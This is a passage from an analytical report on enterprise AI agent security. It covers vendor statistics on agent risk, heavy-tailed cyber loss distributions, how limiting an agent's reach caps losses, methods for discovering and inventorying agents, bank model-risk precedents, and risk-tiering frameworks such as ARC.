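Other reports use units even further from the individual agent. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) covers more than 1,200 production cloud environments but counts organisations rather than agents. Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* finds that half of 500 published agent tools can run commands on the host machine, but it covers the tools available, not those companies have installed.

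| Source | Unit of count | Population | How risk was rated | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tool call | 998,481 calls by API customers' agents | By Claude, from 1 to 10 | The model behind the agents |
| Pluto Security, in Zorz | Finding or session | 74,037 findings at its customers | Automatically, by severity | AI security |
| Token Security | Agent | Customers' agents, number not given | By access and autonomy | Agent security |
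| Neelou and colleagues | Product | 100 agent products | By researchers, from public evidence | AI security (Adversa AI) |
| Teleport | Organisation | 205 security and infrastructure leaders | By the respondents | Access control |
| Cyberhaven | Launch per machine | Companies with over 100 Claude Code users | Launches not rated | Data protection |
| Microsoft | Agent in use | Agents built with two Microsoft tools | Not rated | Agent-building tools and security |
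| Orca Security | Organisation | Over 1,200 cloud environments | From cloud telemetry | Cloud security |
| Reco | Published tool | 500 agent tools | By what the tool can do | Security for online software and AI |

The only table that lists risk agent by agent is from Narayanan and Nagaraj. Its inventory of 17 agents is invented, so it shows what two researchers thought a bank's fleet might look like. Scores run from 1.6 to 35.2, and the top four agents hold about half of the total, slightly less than the 58% they would hold under an exponential distribution.

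A dataset that could settle the question would have one row per agent per month, for every agent in each of several companies, including agents that never ran and agents that the security team discovered late. Each row would record:

- the agent's permissions, weighted by the value of what each one opens
- what else it could reach through other agents and shared tools
- whether a person had to approve its actions, and whether it read text from outside the company
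- how often it ran
- any incident that investigators later traced to it, with the cost

One month of these records would be enough to answer part of the question. An analyst could rank each company's agents by weighted permissions, calculate the share of permissions held by the top 1%, and publish the range across companies. Pooling the companies would recreate the problem with Veza's figures. The same month of records would show whether high access and high autonomy coincide more often than chance predicts. A vendor could publish both results without identifying any customer.

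Records of actions would be harder to collect. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 84% said they could see how AI accesses their systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A study limited to that 49% would probably describe better-run fleets than average.

Testing whether the ranking predicts incidents takes longer, but perhaps not as long as one might expect. If the ranking were worthless, about 3% of later incidents would involve its top 3% of agents. If it were mediocre but useful, the share might be 19%. With fifty incidents, an analyst could require that at least five involve the top 3%. The useful ranking would pass this test 97% of the time and the worthless one less than 2% of the time. If a fleet of 1,000 agents has five incidents a year, ten such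 fleets would supply the fifty in one year. Establishing how the costs are distributed would take far more data, because one very large loss could exceed the other 49 combined.

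## Whether past incidents reveal which agents are dangerous

Some agents have incidents only through bad luck, so a year of incident records may not show a security team which agents to review first.

### Luck and lasting differences

In a fleet of 1,000 identical agents, each with a 1% chance of an incident in any year, about ten will have one in a typical year, so 1% of the agents account for all the incidents. The next year, each of those ten has the same 1% chance as the other 990, so on average they will cause only about 1% of that year's incidents.

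The list can also make useless reviews look effective. If the team reviews the ten agents and changes nothing, the agents' incidents will still fall from ten to 0.1 on average, and the team could easily credit the reviews for this 99% drop. This effect is called regression to the mean. To tell whether the reviews worked, the team would have to compare the ten with agents that also had an incident but got no review.

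A mixed fleet might have 50 agents with a 10% chance of an incident each year and 950 with a chance of about 0.5%. This fleet also averages about ten incidents a year, and its first-year record looks much the same, but about five of the ten agents on the list belong to the dangerous fifty. Together, the ten can be expected to cause about 0.5 incidents the next year, five times as many as ten agents picked at random. If a team knew which agents were the dangerous fifty, any ten it picked from them would average one incident a year, only twice as many as the ten on the list.

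An analyst can tell the two fleets apart by checking whether the same agents rank high again in the next period. About 1% of the agents on the list have another incident the next year in the identical fleet, compared with about 5% in the mixed one. A single company will rarely see the difference, because 90% of identical fleets and 59% of mixed ones have no repeats. Across twenty fleets of each kind, the expected total is about two repeats for the identical fleets and 10.5 for the mixed ones. An analyst who classified a set of twenty fleets as mixed if it had at least six repeats would recognise mixed fleets 95% of the time and mistake identical fleets for mixed ones 2% of the time.

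Studying near misses would show sooner which agents are dangerous. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, compare two Japanese nuclear plants hit by the 2011 tsunami. Fukushima Daini happened to keep an external power line and escaped the complete blackout at Fukushima Daiichi. They ask whether Daini was better or just lucky, which a list of accidents can't show. The nuclear industry therefore also studies near misses and estimates how likely each was to become an accident, and Wheatley and colleagues recommend the same for cyber incidents.

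For an agent, a near miss might be a dangerous action that a control blocked. Suppose near misses are twenty times as common as incidents and happen to the same agents. In the mixed fleet, about 138 agents would have at least one near miss in the first year, and 47 of those would have another in the second year. If the first year's record were useless for predicting the second, only about 19 would. One company could see that difference in its own data after two years, and perhaps after two quarters if near misses were even more common.

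The test can fail in both directions. Companies usually fix or switch off an agent after an incident, so a dangerous agent may not get the chance to repeat it. An agent may also get a new model or new tools between the two periods, in which case the test compares two different agents under the same name. Near misses that nobody acted on are less affected by fixes and shutdowns, but a team would have to be careful about leaving a known danger in place to collect data.

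The team can test its ranking more strictly if it gives each agent a probability as well as a rank. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) judges ways of classifying cyber events by how well they forecast losses. A good forecast is calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as it implies, and is as sharp (narrow) as it can be while staying calibrated. In the identical fleet, giving every agent a 1% chance is calibrated, while giving last year's ten a 50% chance is sharper but badly calibrated. In the mixed fleet, giving 10% to the right fifty agents and 0.5% to the rest is calibrated and sharper than giving everyone 1%.

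### The 1% of users who cause most losses

Proofpoint found that 1% of users cause 76% of data loss events, which could be due to luck, lasting habits, or single episodes that produce many events.

If every user had the same chance of triggering an event, luck alone would give the top 1% of users 76% of events only when events were rare, at about 13 per 1,000 users. At one event per user, their share would be only about 4%. Software that reacts whenever someone copies a file to a USB drive presumably records far more than 13 events per 1,000 users, so luck is unlikely to be the main explanation.

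Bursts are harder to rule out. An employee who copies 500 files in the last week before leaving may trigger 500 events and never appear again. An agent stuck in a loop could do the same in minutes. Proofpoint expects the 1% to change from month to month, which fits bursts better than lasting habits.

A more useful figure would be the share of this month's events that come from *last* month's top 1%. If it were 60%, a team could cover most events by watching the same people. If it were 10%, watching them would still be ten times better than choosing people at random, but the team would miss 90% of events. Proofpoint's 76% is compatible with either figure, as is any claim that 1% of agents cause most incidents.

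### How heavy the tail of cyber losses is

Counting incidents gives a leaked price list the same weight as a stolen customer database. Statistics on the size of losses avoid this problem, but they describe single events at many companies, so a team can't use them to work out how risk is divided among its own agents.

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) analysed 956 events from 2000 to 2008, mainly in the United States, in which organisations lost control of personal data such as credit card or social security numbers. Losses above about 70,000 identities per event followed a Pareto law with a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The exponent was about the same for businesses, schools, governments and medical institutions, and stayed the same while the number of events rose steeply.

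Maillart and Sornette also suggest that such a heavy tail comes mostly from differences in the size of organisations. The number of organisations above a given size S falls roughly as 1/S, and in their data the largest losses grew as S^1.3. A loss of V identities is therefore possible only at organisations above a size proportional to V^(1/1.3), or V^0.77, and the number of organisations that large falls as V^(−0.77). This exponent of 0.77 is within the error of the measured 0.7, so there is almost nothing left to attribute to differences between break-ins. Maillart and Sornette infer that an organisation, once compromised, is about as likely to suffer a large loss as a small one.

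If agents resemble organisations in this respect, the severity of an agent's last incident does little to predict the severity of its next. An agent that leaked ten records in March might in June leak everything it can read. Its reach would be a better guide to how bad an incident could get, and a team can examine that before anything goes wrong. This is an analogy, though, since nobody has repeated the calculation for agents.

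Later data on hacks have an even heavier tail. Wheatley and colleagues studied 1,713 American breaches of more than 10,000 records each, from 2005 to 2017. For hacks, the exponent was 0.6–0.7 before 2007, in line with Maillart and Sornette, and fell to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. Other breaches, such as accidental disclosures and lost laptops, showed no clear trend. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that Edwards and colleagues argued in 2016 that breaches were not becoming heavier-tailed.

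The shape of the tail is also uncertain. For hacks since 2014, a lognormal distribution fitted as well as a Pareto distribution capped at 3 billion records, the size of the largest hack. Only a Pareto distribution with no cap fitted significantly worse.

The cost of breaches may also have a lighter tail than the number of records, because large breaches cost less per record. If the tail exponent for records is α and cost grows as the number of records to the power k, the tail exponent for cost is α/k. Wheatley and colleagues cite two estimates of k, 0.76 and 0.3. With an α of 0.35, these give exponents for cost of 0.46 and 1.17. The true cost tail is probably somewhat heavier than the formula implies, because breaches of the same size can differ widely in cost.

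Studies that measure losses in money mostly find exponents below 1. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, cite earlier work that estimates an exponent of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, the same range as for nuclear accident losses. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, estimated the exponent separately for each type of event, using 3,792 losses from 2008 to 2020. The typical estimate was below 0.5, but some types varied much more than others, especially the unauthorised use of personal data to contact people. For malicious data breaches, the average loss was $25 million and the median only about $0.5 million. A formal test did not distinguish between one model for all types and a separate model for each, so the apparent differences between types may be partly noise.

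Peters and colleagues grouped losses from the same database by industry and found that the estimated Pareto exponent depends heavily on the method. For the information sector, six standard methods gave exponents from 0.09 to 0.26. The lowest can't be right for large losses. The fits start from the sector's smallest recorded loss, $1, and with that minimum an exponent of 0.09 would put about 90 of the sector's 668 losses above $5 billion, the largest loss recorded. An exponent of 0.26 would put about two above that amount, which is much closer to the data.

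The largest loss figures are also the least reliable. Peters and colleagues warn that companies often report losses of $1 billion or more as round numbers and may never pay them in full. The estimates remained unstable even without the largest losses, so a few bad records aren't the only cause.

The newest estimate concerns events that hit several companies at once, as the thefts through Drift did. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to find over 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Insurance pays only part of a loss, so they measured each event by the number of companies that claimed, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. All four events from a published list of cyber catastrophes were among the ten largest by this measure, which suggests it is a reasonable proxy for cost.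 Events ten times larger were five to seven times rarer, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.7 to 0.85 (log₁₀ 5 to log₁₀ 7). A blog post, *infinite moments*, reports that Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2025) also found exponents below 1 in all the cyber data they examined.

*Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) is closer to a team's own situation because it covers a single organisation. The 100 largest of its 60,767 security events took 25% of the staff time spent on responses. If response times follow a Pareto law, that share implies an exponent of about 1.28, and the largest 1% of events would take 37% of the time. This tail is much lighter than the others, perhaps partly because an organisation can spend only so many staff hours on any one event.

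| Source | Measure of size | Events | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities lost | 956 events, 2000–2008 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Records lost | US hacks before 2007 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Records lost | US hacks after 2015 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Malavasi and colleagues | Money | 3,792 losses, 2008–2020 | Mostly below 0.5 |
| Peters and colleagues | Money | 668 losses in the information sector | 0.09–0.26, depending on method |
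| Henderson and colleagues | Companies that claimed | Over 150 multi-company events, 2020–2024 | 0.7–0.85 |
| *Designing Organizations* | Staff time | 60,767 events in one organisation | 1.28, if Pareto |

### What an exponent below 1 does to the average

A Pareto distribution with no upper limit has an infinite average if α is 1 or less. With α = 0.7, losses ten times as large are only five times rarer, so each tenfold range of losses adds about twice as much to the average as the range below it, and the total grows without limit. With α = 1.5, losses ten times as large are 32 times rarer, so each range adds only about a third as much as the one below it, and the average is three times the minimum loss.

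Any actual set of losses has a finite average, but when α is below 1, that average tends to keep rising as more losses occur. Maillart and Sornette show that total losses grow as the number of events to the power 1/α. With their exponent, ten times as many events typically produce about 27 times the total loss. A team that estimates its average loss from a short record will therefore usually underestimate it.

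The largest loss also remains a large share of the total however long the record gets. With α = 0.7, the total is on average about 3.3 times the largest single loss. In Wheatley and colleagues' data, one breach of 3 billion records made up 30% of the total by their account, or 21% of the 14 billion records they give elsewhere. If a team ranked its agents by the money each had lost, a single event would put one agent far ahead of the rest, even if all the agents were identical.

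Forecasts have the same problem. In 2018, Wheatley and colleagues forecast how many records hackers would steal in the United States in the second half of that year. The median was 0.5 billion, but the average was 1.6 billion, because they put the chance of more than 7 billion at about 5%.

### Why limiting reach helps

An agent's reach can put a cap on its losses. Suppose the smallest loss is 1 and any loss that would have exceeded a cap C stops there, because the agent can't get at anything more. For a Pareto law with α other than 1, the average loss is

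1 + (C^(1 − α) − 1) / (1 − α).

With α = 0.7 and losses capped at 1,000,000, the average loss is about 208. Lowering the cap to 10,000 cuts it to about 50, while the median stays at 2.7. Only about one incident in 630 exceeds the lower cap, but under the higher cap those incidents account for about 83% of the average loss.

In a fleet with ten incidents a year, an incident that large would happen about once every 63 years on average, so its operators could probably never tell from their own records whether the lower cap had done any good. The benefit also depends on how heavy the tail is, as the same calculation shows for three of the exponents above.

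| Tail exponent | Average loss, cap of 1,000,000 | Average loss, cap of 10,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (recent hacks) | 12,220 | 612 | 95% |
| 0.7 (identity losses, 2000–2008) | 208 | 50 | 76% |
| 1.28 (staff time in one organisation) | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4% |

If losses from agents resemble those from recent hacks, limiting what agents can reach could matter more than almost anything else a team does. If they resemble the staff time that one organisation spent on its security events, lowering the cap on losses a hundredfold would save very little, and the team would do better to prevent ordinary incidents.

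### The objection that real losses have a limit

Chen and Wang accept that money is finite, so no company can lose an infinite amount. But they argue that models with an infinite average loss often fit the data better, and that adding a limit can give varying or even misleading results.

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, explain why past losses can't show whether losses have an upper limit. If the limit is far above the largest loss so far, the data look the same as they would without one. The limit still makes the true average finite, and an analyst who knows both the limit and the tail exponent can calculate that average.

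The objection is therefore right about the average, but past losses are still not a safe guide. A few hundred recorded losses would look nearly the same whether the cap was 10,000 or 1,000,000, yet the average is four times as high with the larger cap. Anyone estimating the average has to find the cap from something other than the loss record.

The largest possible loss is easier to estimate for agents than for earthquakes. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the largest existing store of data determines the largest possible breach. Similarly, an agent that can read 10,000 customer records can't leak a million, unless it can reach more through other agents or shared tools. A team can check what an agent can reach before any incident, and can often lower the limit by removing access the agent doesn't need.

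The way the cap works hardly affects the result. In the calculation above, losses that would have exceeded the cap stop at it, which Taleb and Cirillo call an absorbing barrier. If losses above the cap never happened and smaller ones took their place, the two averages would be about 145 and 35, still a 76% reduction.

Dividing the same access among more agents is not a substitute for lowering the cap. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, prove that when α is 1 or less, spreading exposure over several independent losses makes a total above any given size more likely. Suppose a company replaces one agent with ten, each as likely to have an incident as the original but losing a tenth as much when it does. With α = 0.7 and no cap, the chance of a very large total loss roughly doubles, whereas with α = 1.5 it falls to about a third. A similar result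 holds for capped losses if the cap is high enough. The worst possible total becomes much rarer, because all ten agents would have to reach their caps at once, but the expected loss stays the same.

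## Whether organisations can list all their agents

A security team can limit an agent's access only if it knows the agent exists. All three positions on where to look first depend on having a list of agents to rank, secure or connect into a graph, and most of the figures so far describe agents that somebody had already found. Security specialists disagree about how complete such lists are, and surveys and telemetry provide evidence on different parts of that question.

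### What security staff report

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. Of these, 68% were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents. Yet 82% said their organisation had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

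If both percentages cover all respondents, at least half of them must have given both answers. The two answers can both be true, although the Cloud Security Alliance's press release treats them as a contradiction. The Alliance's own report, *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), distinguishes between knowing roughly what is running, which is enough for everyday work, and being sure that every agent is known and within limits. A respondent who sees 95% of the agents could honestly claim high visibility and still find a new one every month.

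Finding unknown agents can also be a good sign, because an organisation that never searches would find none and be among the 18% that reported no unknown agents. The press release's headline says 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents were describing agents they had found.

The survey also doesn't show how many agents were missing. If every agent had a 2% chance of being discovered unexpectedly during the year, an organisation with 85 agents would have an 82% chance of at least one such discovery. The headline figure could therefore come from lists that are 98% complete or from lists that leave out most of the fleet.

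Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives finished in June, asked whether they could identify *all* the agents in their environment. Only 47% were confident that they could, and fewer than 30% strongly agreed. Okta sells identity software, so it benefits from findings of low confidence, much as Token Security benefits from findings of unknown agents. The wording probably explains a good part of the gap between 68% and 47%, since "all" is a much higher bar than "high visibility".

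Leaders' confidence is a poor guide to how well their organisations control AI access. SecurityBuzz's *AvePoint Report Finds AI Adoption Outpacing Enterprise Oversight* describes a survey of 750 enterprise leaders, most of whom were confident that they could prevent unauthorised AI access to company data. However, 72% of the "very confident" and 62% of the "extremely confident" had experienced such an incident in the previous year.

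Organisations are also better at documenting agents than at retiring them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% clearly document what their agents are for, but only 21% have a formal process for retiring them and 19% are highly confident that they retire them fully. If nobody updates the list, it accumulates entries for agents that no longer exist. Removing an agent from the list without deleting its credential is worse, because the dormant agent keeps its access and the team can no longer see it.

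### How many agents organisations have

Telemetry doesn't depend on what a respondent knows or wants to admit, but it covers only agents that the vendor's product can detect, at companies that bought it. Markovic reports that, in Nudge Security's records, the median organisation with any agents had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of the organisations had agents on at least two.

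An organisation with seven agents doesn't need triage. A team that can do thirty close reviews a quarter could review all seven in about three weeks. At that rate it could review a fleet of 120 once a year, so it would only have to decide the order of the reviews. A small company may not have the staff for thirty reviews a quarter, but it could still review seven agents in a few months.

Large fleets may contain most of the world's agents. In Nudge's data, half of the organisations had seven agents or fewer and 44% had more than ten, which leaves at most about 6% with eight, nine or ten. Fleet sizes must therefore vary widely. A lognormal distribution that roughly matches the two figures has a σ of about 2.5. It puts only 2% of organisations above 1,000 agents, but they hold about 70% of all agents. The true share could be much lower, because the two figures are close together and this estimate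 extrapolates far beyond them. Still, it is quite possible that most organisations can review all their agents but that most agents are in fleets too large for anyone to review in full.

Survey estimates don't pin down fleet sizes any better. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, paid for by Strata Identity, 58% of organisations said they had between 1 and 100 agents, which could mean a trivial amount of work or a full year's. Nightfall AI (2026) gives a median of 10 or 11 AI *tools* per organisation and at least 52 in the top tenth, but one tool can host many agents or none. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a Reco finding that also counts tools rather than agents.

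Nudge's median probably understates the size of whole fleets. Nudge most often found agents on platforms such as Atlassian's Rovo, Zapier and ChatGPT, where they run in the cloud rather than on employees' computers. Token Security found more than two thirds of its customers' agents on employees' computers. A company with seven agents in Nudge's records might have another fifty coding assistants on its engineers' laptops, and whether it needs triage depends on whether it counts them.

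### How discovery works

Security teams have five main ways of finding agents, and each works well for some kinds and badly for others.

The easiest way for a company to list its agents is to use the records of the platforms they were built on. These platforms generally keep a list of agents, often with each agent's creator and connections, which an administrator can download. The list can include agents that have never run. But the administrator has to know that the company uses the platform, and every platform has its own console and its own way of describing permissions. An agent that an employee builds in a personal account won't be on any list the company can open.

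Login and authorisation records can reveal platforms that nobody told the security team about. When an employee lets an AI tool read her email or files, the email provider issues the tool a token, known as an OAuth grant, and records what it covers. Nudge saw at least one Anthropic integration in 74% of organisations and an OpenAI integration in 67%. But a grant identifies only the tool, so somebody who connects Zapier to her mailbox once could build ten agents that all use the same connection. If she builds an agent inside the sales database, it uses the access she already has there, so the company's login system may have no new identity to record.

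Employees can also bypass grants. Moore (2026) reports in *The risks of AI spread faster* that workers are giving AI tools their logins and even their passwords. An agent that signs in with a person's password creates no grant and looks like that person in the login records.

Scanning employees' machines finds the agents that the first two methods are most likely to miss. Security software on a laptop can list running programs, browser and code editor extensions, and the settings files where coding assistants record their connections to tools. CrowdStrike's 18,000 agents were all on employees' machines. The scan misses agents that run inside a cloud platform, even if an employee built them on the scanned laptop, and it doesn't cover contractors' own computers.

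For agents that run as cloud services, the team can read the company's cloud configuration, which is the provider's record of every program, account and permission. Agents may not be labelled there, so the team scans for signs of them, such as an account with permission to call a language model or a stored key from a company that sells one. Because the scan reads settings rather than activity, it can also find dormant agents. It can't find anything in a cloud account that a department opened with its own credit card. It also flags some programs that aren't agents, such as one that calls a model once to translate a sentence.

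The fifth method is to watch network traffic. A gateway between the company's network and the internet records which machines contact the model companies, so it can detect a home-made agent that uses no known platform. But it misses data that travels directly between cloud services, as it does under OAuth grants, which made up most of the connections Nudge saw. It also misses dormant agents, because they send no traffic.

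Some agents will escape all five. Suppose an employee opens a personal account on a little-known platform, gives an agent there her work password and manages it from her own laptop. The company's records would show her signing in to her work account, perhaps at odd hours.

An organisation that uses several methods also has to work out which records refer to the same agent. A platform may list "Renewals helper", the login records may show a grant to Zapier under a sales manager's name, and the customer database may show only the sales manager. The credential is often the best link between these records, but it fails when several agents share one. Incident investigators already have to combine evidence in this way. Palo Alto Networks' investigators needed at least two sources to establish what had happened in 87% of the more than 750 cyber incidents they examined in 2025, according to Help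 Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*.

### What an inventory has to record

An organisation can count its agents from a list of names, but to rank them for triage it must also record the facts that determine how likely each agent is to cause harm and how bad that harm could be.

| Field | What the team uses it for | Where the team can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Knowing who can approve changes or a shutdown | Platform's record of the creator, then a question to that person |
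| Purpose and normal schedule | Spotting excess permissions and telling idle agents from abandoned ones | The owner |
| Credential, and whose it is | Finding borrowed access and agents that share a key | Authorisation records, cloud configuration |
| Permissions and sensitivity of the data | Estimating the largest possible loss | The systems that the credential opens |
| What can start it, and whether it reads outside text | Estimating the chance of a hijacking | Platform settings |
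| Agents and tools it calls, and agents that call it | Calculating its effective reach | Platform settings, activity logs |
| Actions that need a person's approval | Estimating the chance that a mistake goes through | Platform settings, checked by a test |
| Last run and current status | Finding dormant agents | Activity logs |
| How and when the team last checked the row | Knowing which facts may be out of date | The team itself |

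Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, propose a form for rating agents that covers much of the same information in twelve dimensions. Two of these would be useful additions to the table: whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, and whether the agent keeps a memory between sessions, which could let a planted instruction persist. The form records each agent's type, name, ID, industry and region but not its owner, so a team may give an agent a high risk rating without knowing whom to contact about it.

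Organisations seem to lack the most useful information about their agents. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, most could explain what their agents were for, but far fewer could define what the agents could access, when they would lose that access or which other systems could inherit it. Purpose is the easiest field to fill in, but it hardly helps with ranking on its own, because "answers questions about orders" could describe an agent that reads one table or one that can issue refunds.

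Owners are also the slowest source. At ten minutes per agent, asking about 1,000 agents would take about 167 hours that the team could otherwise spend on reviews. Software can collect credentials, permissions and the date of the last run for most agents it finds. The team could use those fields to rank agents roughly, then question only the owners of agents that rank near the top or have too little data to rank.

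### Registries and the example of bank models

Microsoft recommends one central registry for the whole organisation. It would list approved agents, agents from other companies and unapproved agents that the security team discovers, which the team could then restrict or quarantine. A single record would solve the problem of 15 consoles, but it would still omit any agents that the discovery methods miss.

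Whether a registry is complete also depends on what counts as an agent. Microsoft's published statistics leave out agents that have been idle for 28 days, which is reasonable for measuring adoption, but a registry that did the same would omit every dormant agent. Microsoft also says that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work, but this figure comes from a survey of data security professionals, not from its telemetry, so it doesn't measure how many agents a registry would be missing.

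Banks have for years kept a similar inventory of their models, the mathematical methods that turn data into estimates such as a borrower's chance of default. A wrong or misused model can lose a bank a lot of money. In its 2011 *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (letter SR 11-7), the Federal Reserve told banks to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired.

The full guidance, in a copy from the FDIC (2024), the agency that insures American bank deposits, is close to what a team would want for agents. Each department may keep its own model inventory, but one named party has to maintain a list for the whole firm. Each entry should give the model's purpose, restrictions on its use, the sources of its inputs, any other models it depends on, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned checks. Model owners have to report new or changed models promptly,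 and internal auditors check that the inventory is accurate and complete.

Under the guidance, a variation of a model also gets its own entry, cross-referenced to the others, if it needs separate validation. By the same rule, 600 identical coding assistants with the same access could share one entry, while the copy on the database administrator's laptop would get its own.

The comparison has limits, because a bank's models usually come out of formal projects whose developers expect their work to be checked. A sales manager can build an agent quickly and may not think of it as software. The Cloud Security Alliance proposes that creating an agent should always prompt the company to name an owner, record a purpose and review permissions. That could work on platforms the company controls, but it would miss agents that employees build through personal accounts.

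Bank regulators have also weakened the precedent at a time when it might have been useful for agents. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 letter. It calls an inventory "common industry practice" instead of telling banks to keep one, and it no longer mentions recently retired models. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Only the 2026 letter excludes agentic AI, although Liu and colleagues write that both do. Under the 2011 definition, an agent that estimated credit risk might well have counted as a model, though one that sent emails would not have.

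American regulators do pay attention to banks' agents. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. By June, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. A separate framework from the OCC (2026) covers agents under the heading "Super Intelligence" and includes an example of how to sort them into tiers. Examiners who ask a bank to sort its agents will presumably want to see a list of them first.

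### Estimating how many agents are missing

An auditor can get some idea of whether a list of agents is complete by checking how much the results of two discovery methods overlap, even though nobody can name the missing agents. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

Suppose one method finds 200 agents and a second finds 150, with 60 agents on both lists. The second method has found 60 of the first method's 200, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all agents, then its 150 are 30% of the fleet, and the fleet has 500. In general, when the methods find n₁ and n₂ agents with m in common,

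estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The two lists together contain 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different agents, so about 210 of the estimated 500 are unlisted. Chance alone makes the estimate of 500 uncertain by about 80 either way, so the fleet probably has between 420 and 580 agents.

The calculation assumes that an agent on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. But most methods find official agents with proper accounts and regular traffic more easily than forgotten experiments. The overlap between the lists therefore consists largely of easy-to-find agents, so the second method looks more thorough than it is and the estimate is too low.

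A fleet of 700 agents can produce the same three numbers if, for example, 200 are easy to find and 500 are hard.

| | Easy agents (200) | Hard agents (500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method finds | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Second method finds | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Both methods find | 50 | 10 | 60 |

Within each group, the two methods are independent. The team would still estimate a total of 500 agents, with 210 unlisted, when the true number unlisted is 410. If it could tell the groups apart and apply the formula to each, it would correctly get 100 × 100 / 50 = 200 easy agents and 100 × 50 / 10 = 500 hard ones. Splitting the lists by platform or department might remove part of the error.

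Splitting does not help with agents that neither method can detect. A laptop scan and a network gateway both miss an agent that runs in one cloud service and connects only to another, so an estimate from those two methods leaves out all such agents.

The formula can also overestimate the fleet. Platform lists mostly contain cloud agents, and laptop scans find local ones. If the first found 200 agents and the second 150, with only five in common, the formula would estimate a fleet of 6,000, even if the two methods together had found nearly every agent. Failing to recognise that the same agent is on both lists also raises the estimate. With 20 missed matches, the overlap in the original example falls from 60 to 40 and the estimate rises from 500 to 750. The formula is therefore most reliable when each method could have found almost any agent and the lists are matched carefully.

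A thorough search of a small random sample avoids most of these problems. The team could pick fifty employees at random and go through their accounts, machines and automations with each of them. If this turned up 40 agents and 24 were already in the inventory, the inventory would cover roughly 60% of the agents that employees run, give or take 15 percentage points. The team would need a separate sample of cloud accounts to find agents that no particular employee runs. Some employees may also not mention an agent they weren't supposed to have.

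Unlisted agents can remove much of the benefit of ranking. In a fleet of 500 with lognormal risk (σ = 2), the thirty riskiest agents carry 67% of the total risk. If the team knows of only 290 and the other 210 are just as risky on average, the thirty riskiest listed agents carry about 45% of the fleet's risk, even with perfect ratings. That share is about 31% if unlisted agents are twice as risky on average as listed ones, and about 57% if they are half as risky. Unlisted agents could be riskier because nobody has checked their permissions, or less risky because many of them may be small personal experiments with access to very little.

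## How to divide review effort across a fleet

Security teams usually plan their work by sorting their inventory of agents into tiers by risk and requiring a set of controls for each tier. A team with limited hours also needs to know how much risk an hour of work on each agent would remove, because the riskiest agents may not be the ones where that hour removes the most risk.

### Two tiering rules and one document indexer

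In ARC (Liu and colleagues, July 2026), a reviewer scores each agent 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, such as how freely it acts, how many systems it reaches and how sensitive its data is. An agent goes into the top tier if any score is 3, or if it has full autonomy and people can only watch. It goes into the lowest tier only if all twelve scores are 1. ARC also averages the scores, but the average never changes the tier, because any agent that reaches the cut-off of 1.5 has at least one score above 1 and is already excluded from the lowest tier.

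They argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. One of their examples is a decision support agent that reads regulated data. Its average is only 1.42, which alone would have put it in the lowest tier.

The drawback is that the top tier gets very full. Liu and colleagues rate seven typical kinds of agent and put four in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest. Even a code editor's autocomplete tool, which changes nothing until a programmer accepts its suggestion, is in the middle tier because it retains session context and has access to internal code. A fleet with equal numbers of each kind would have about 570 top-tier agents per 1,000. At thirty reviews a quarter, the team would need almost five years to review them all once.

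The top tier fills up because a high score on any one of the twelve dimensions puts an agent in it. If a tenth of the fleet scored high on each dimension, the tier would hold 10% of the fleet when the same agents scored high every time, but 72% when the dimensions were independent. Some of the criteria for a high score are also easy to meet. A meeting assistant that remembers its user's preferences from month to month scores 3 for long-term memory, even if it never sees anything confidential.

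An agent's tier can also depend on one doubtful score. Liu and colleagues define transaction agents as able to execute financial or commercial actions, but they give their example transaction agent a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. A 3, the score for full authority to execute transactions, would move it from the middle tier to the top.

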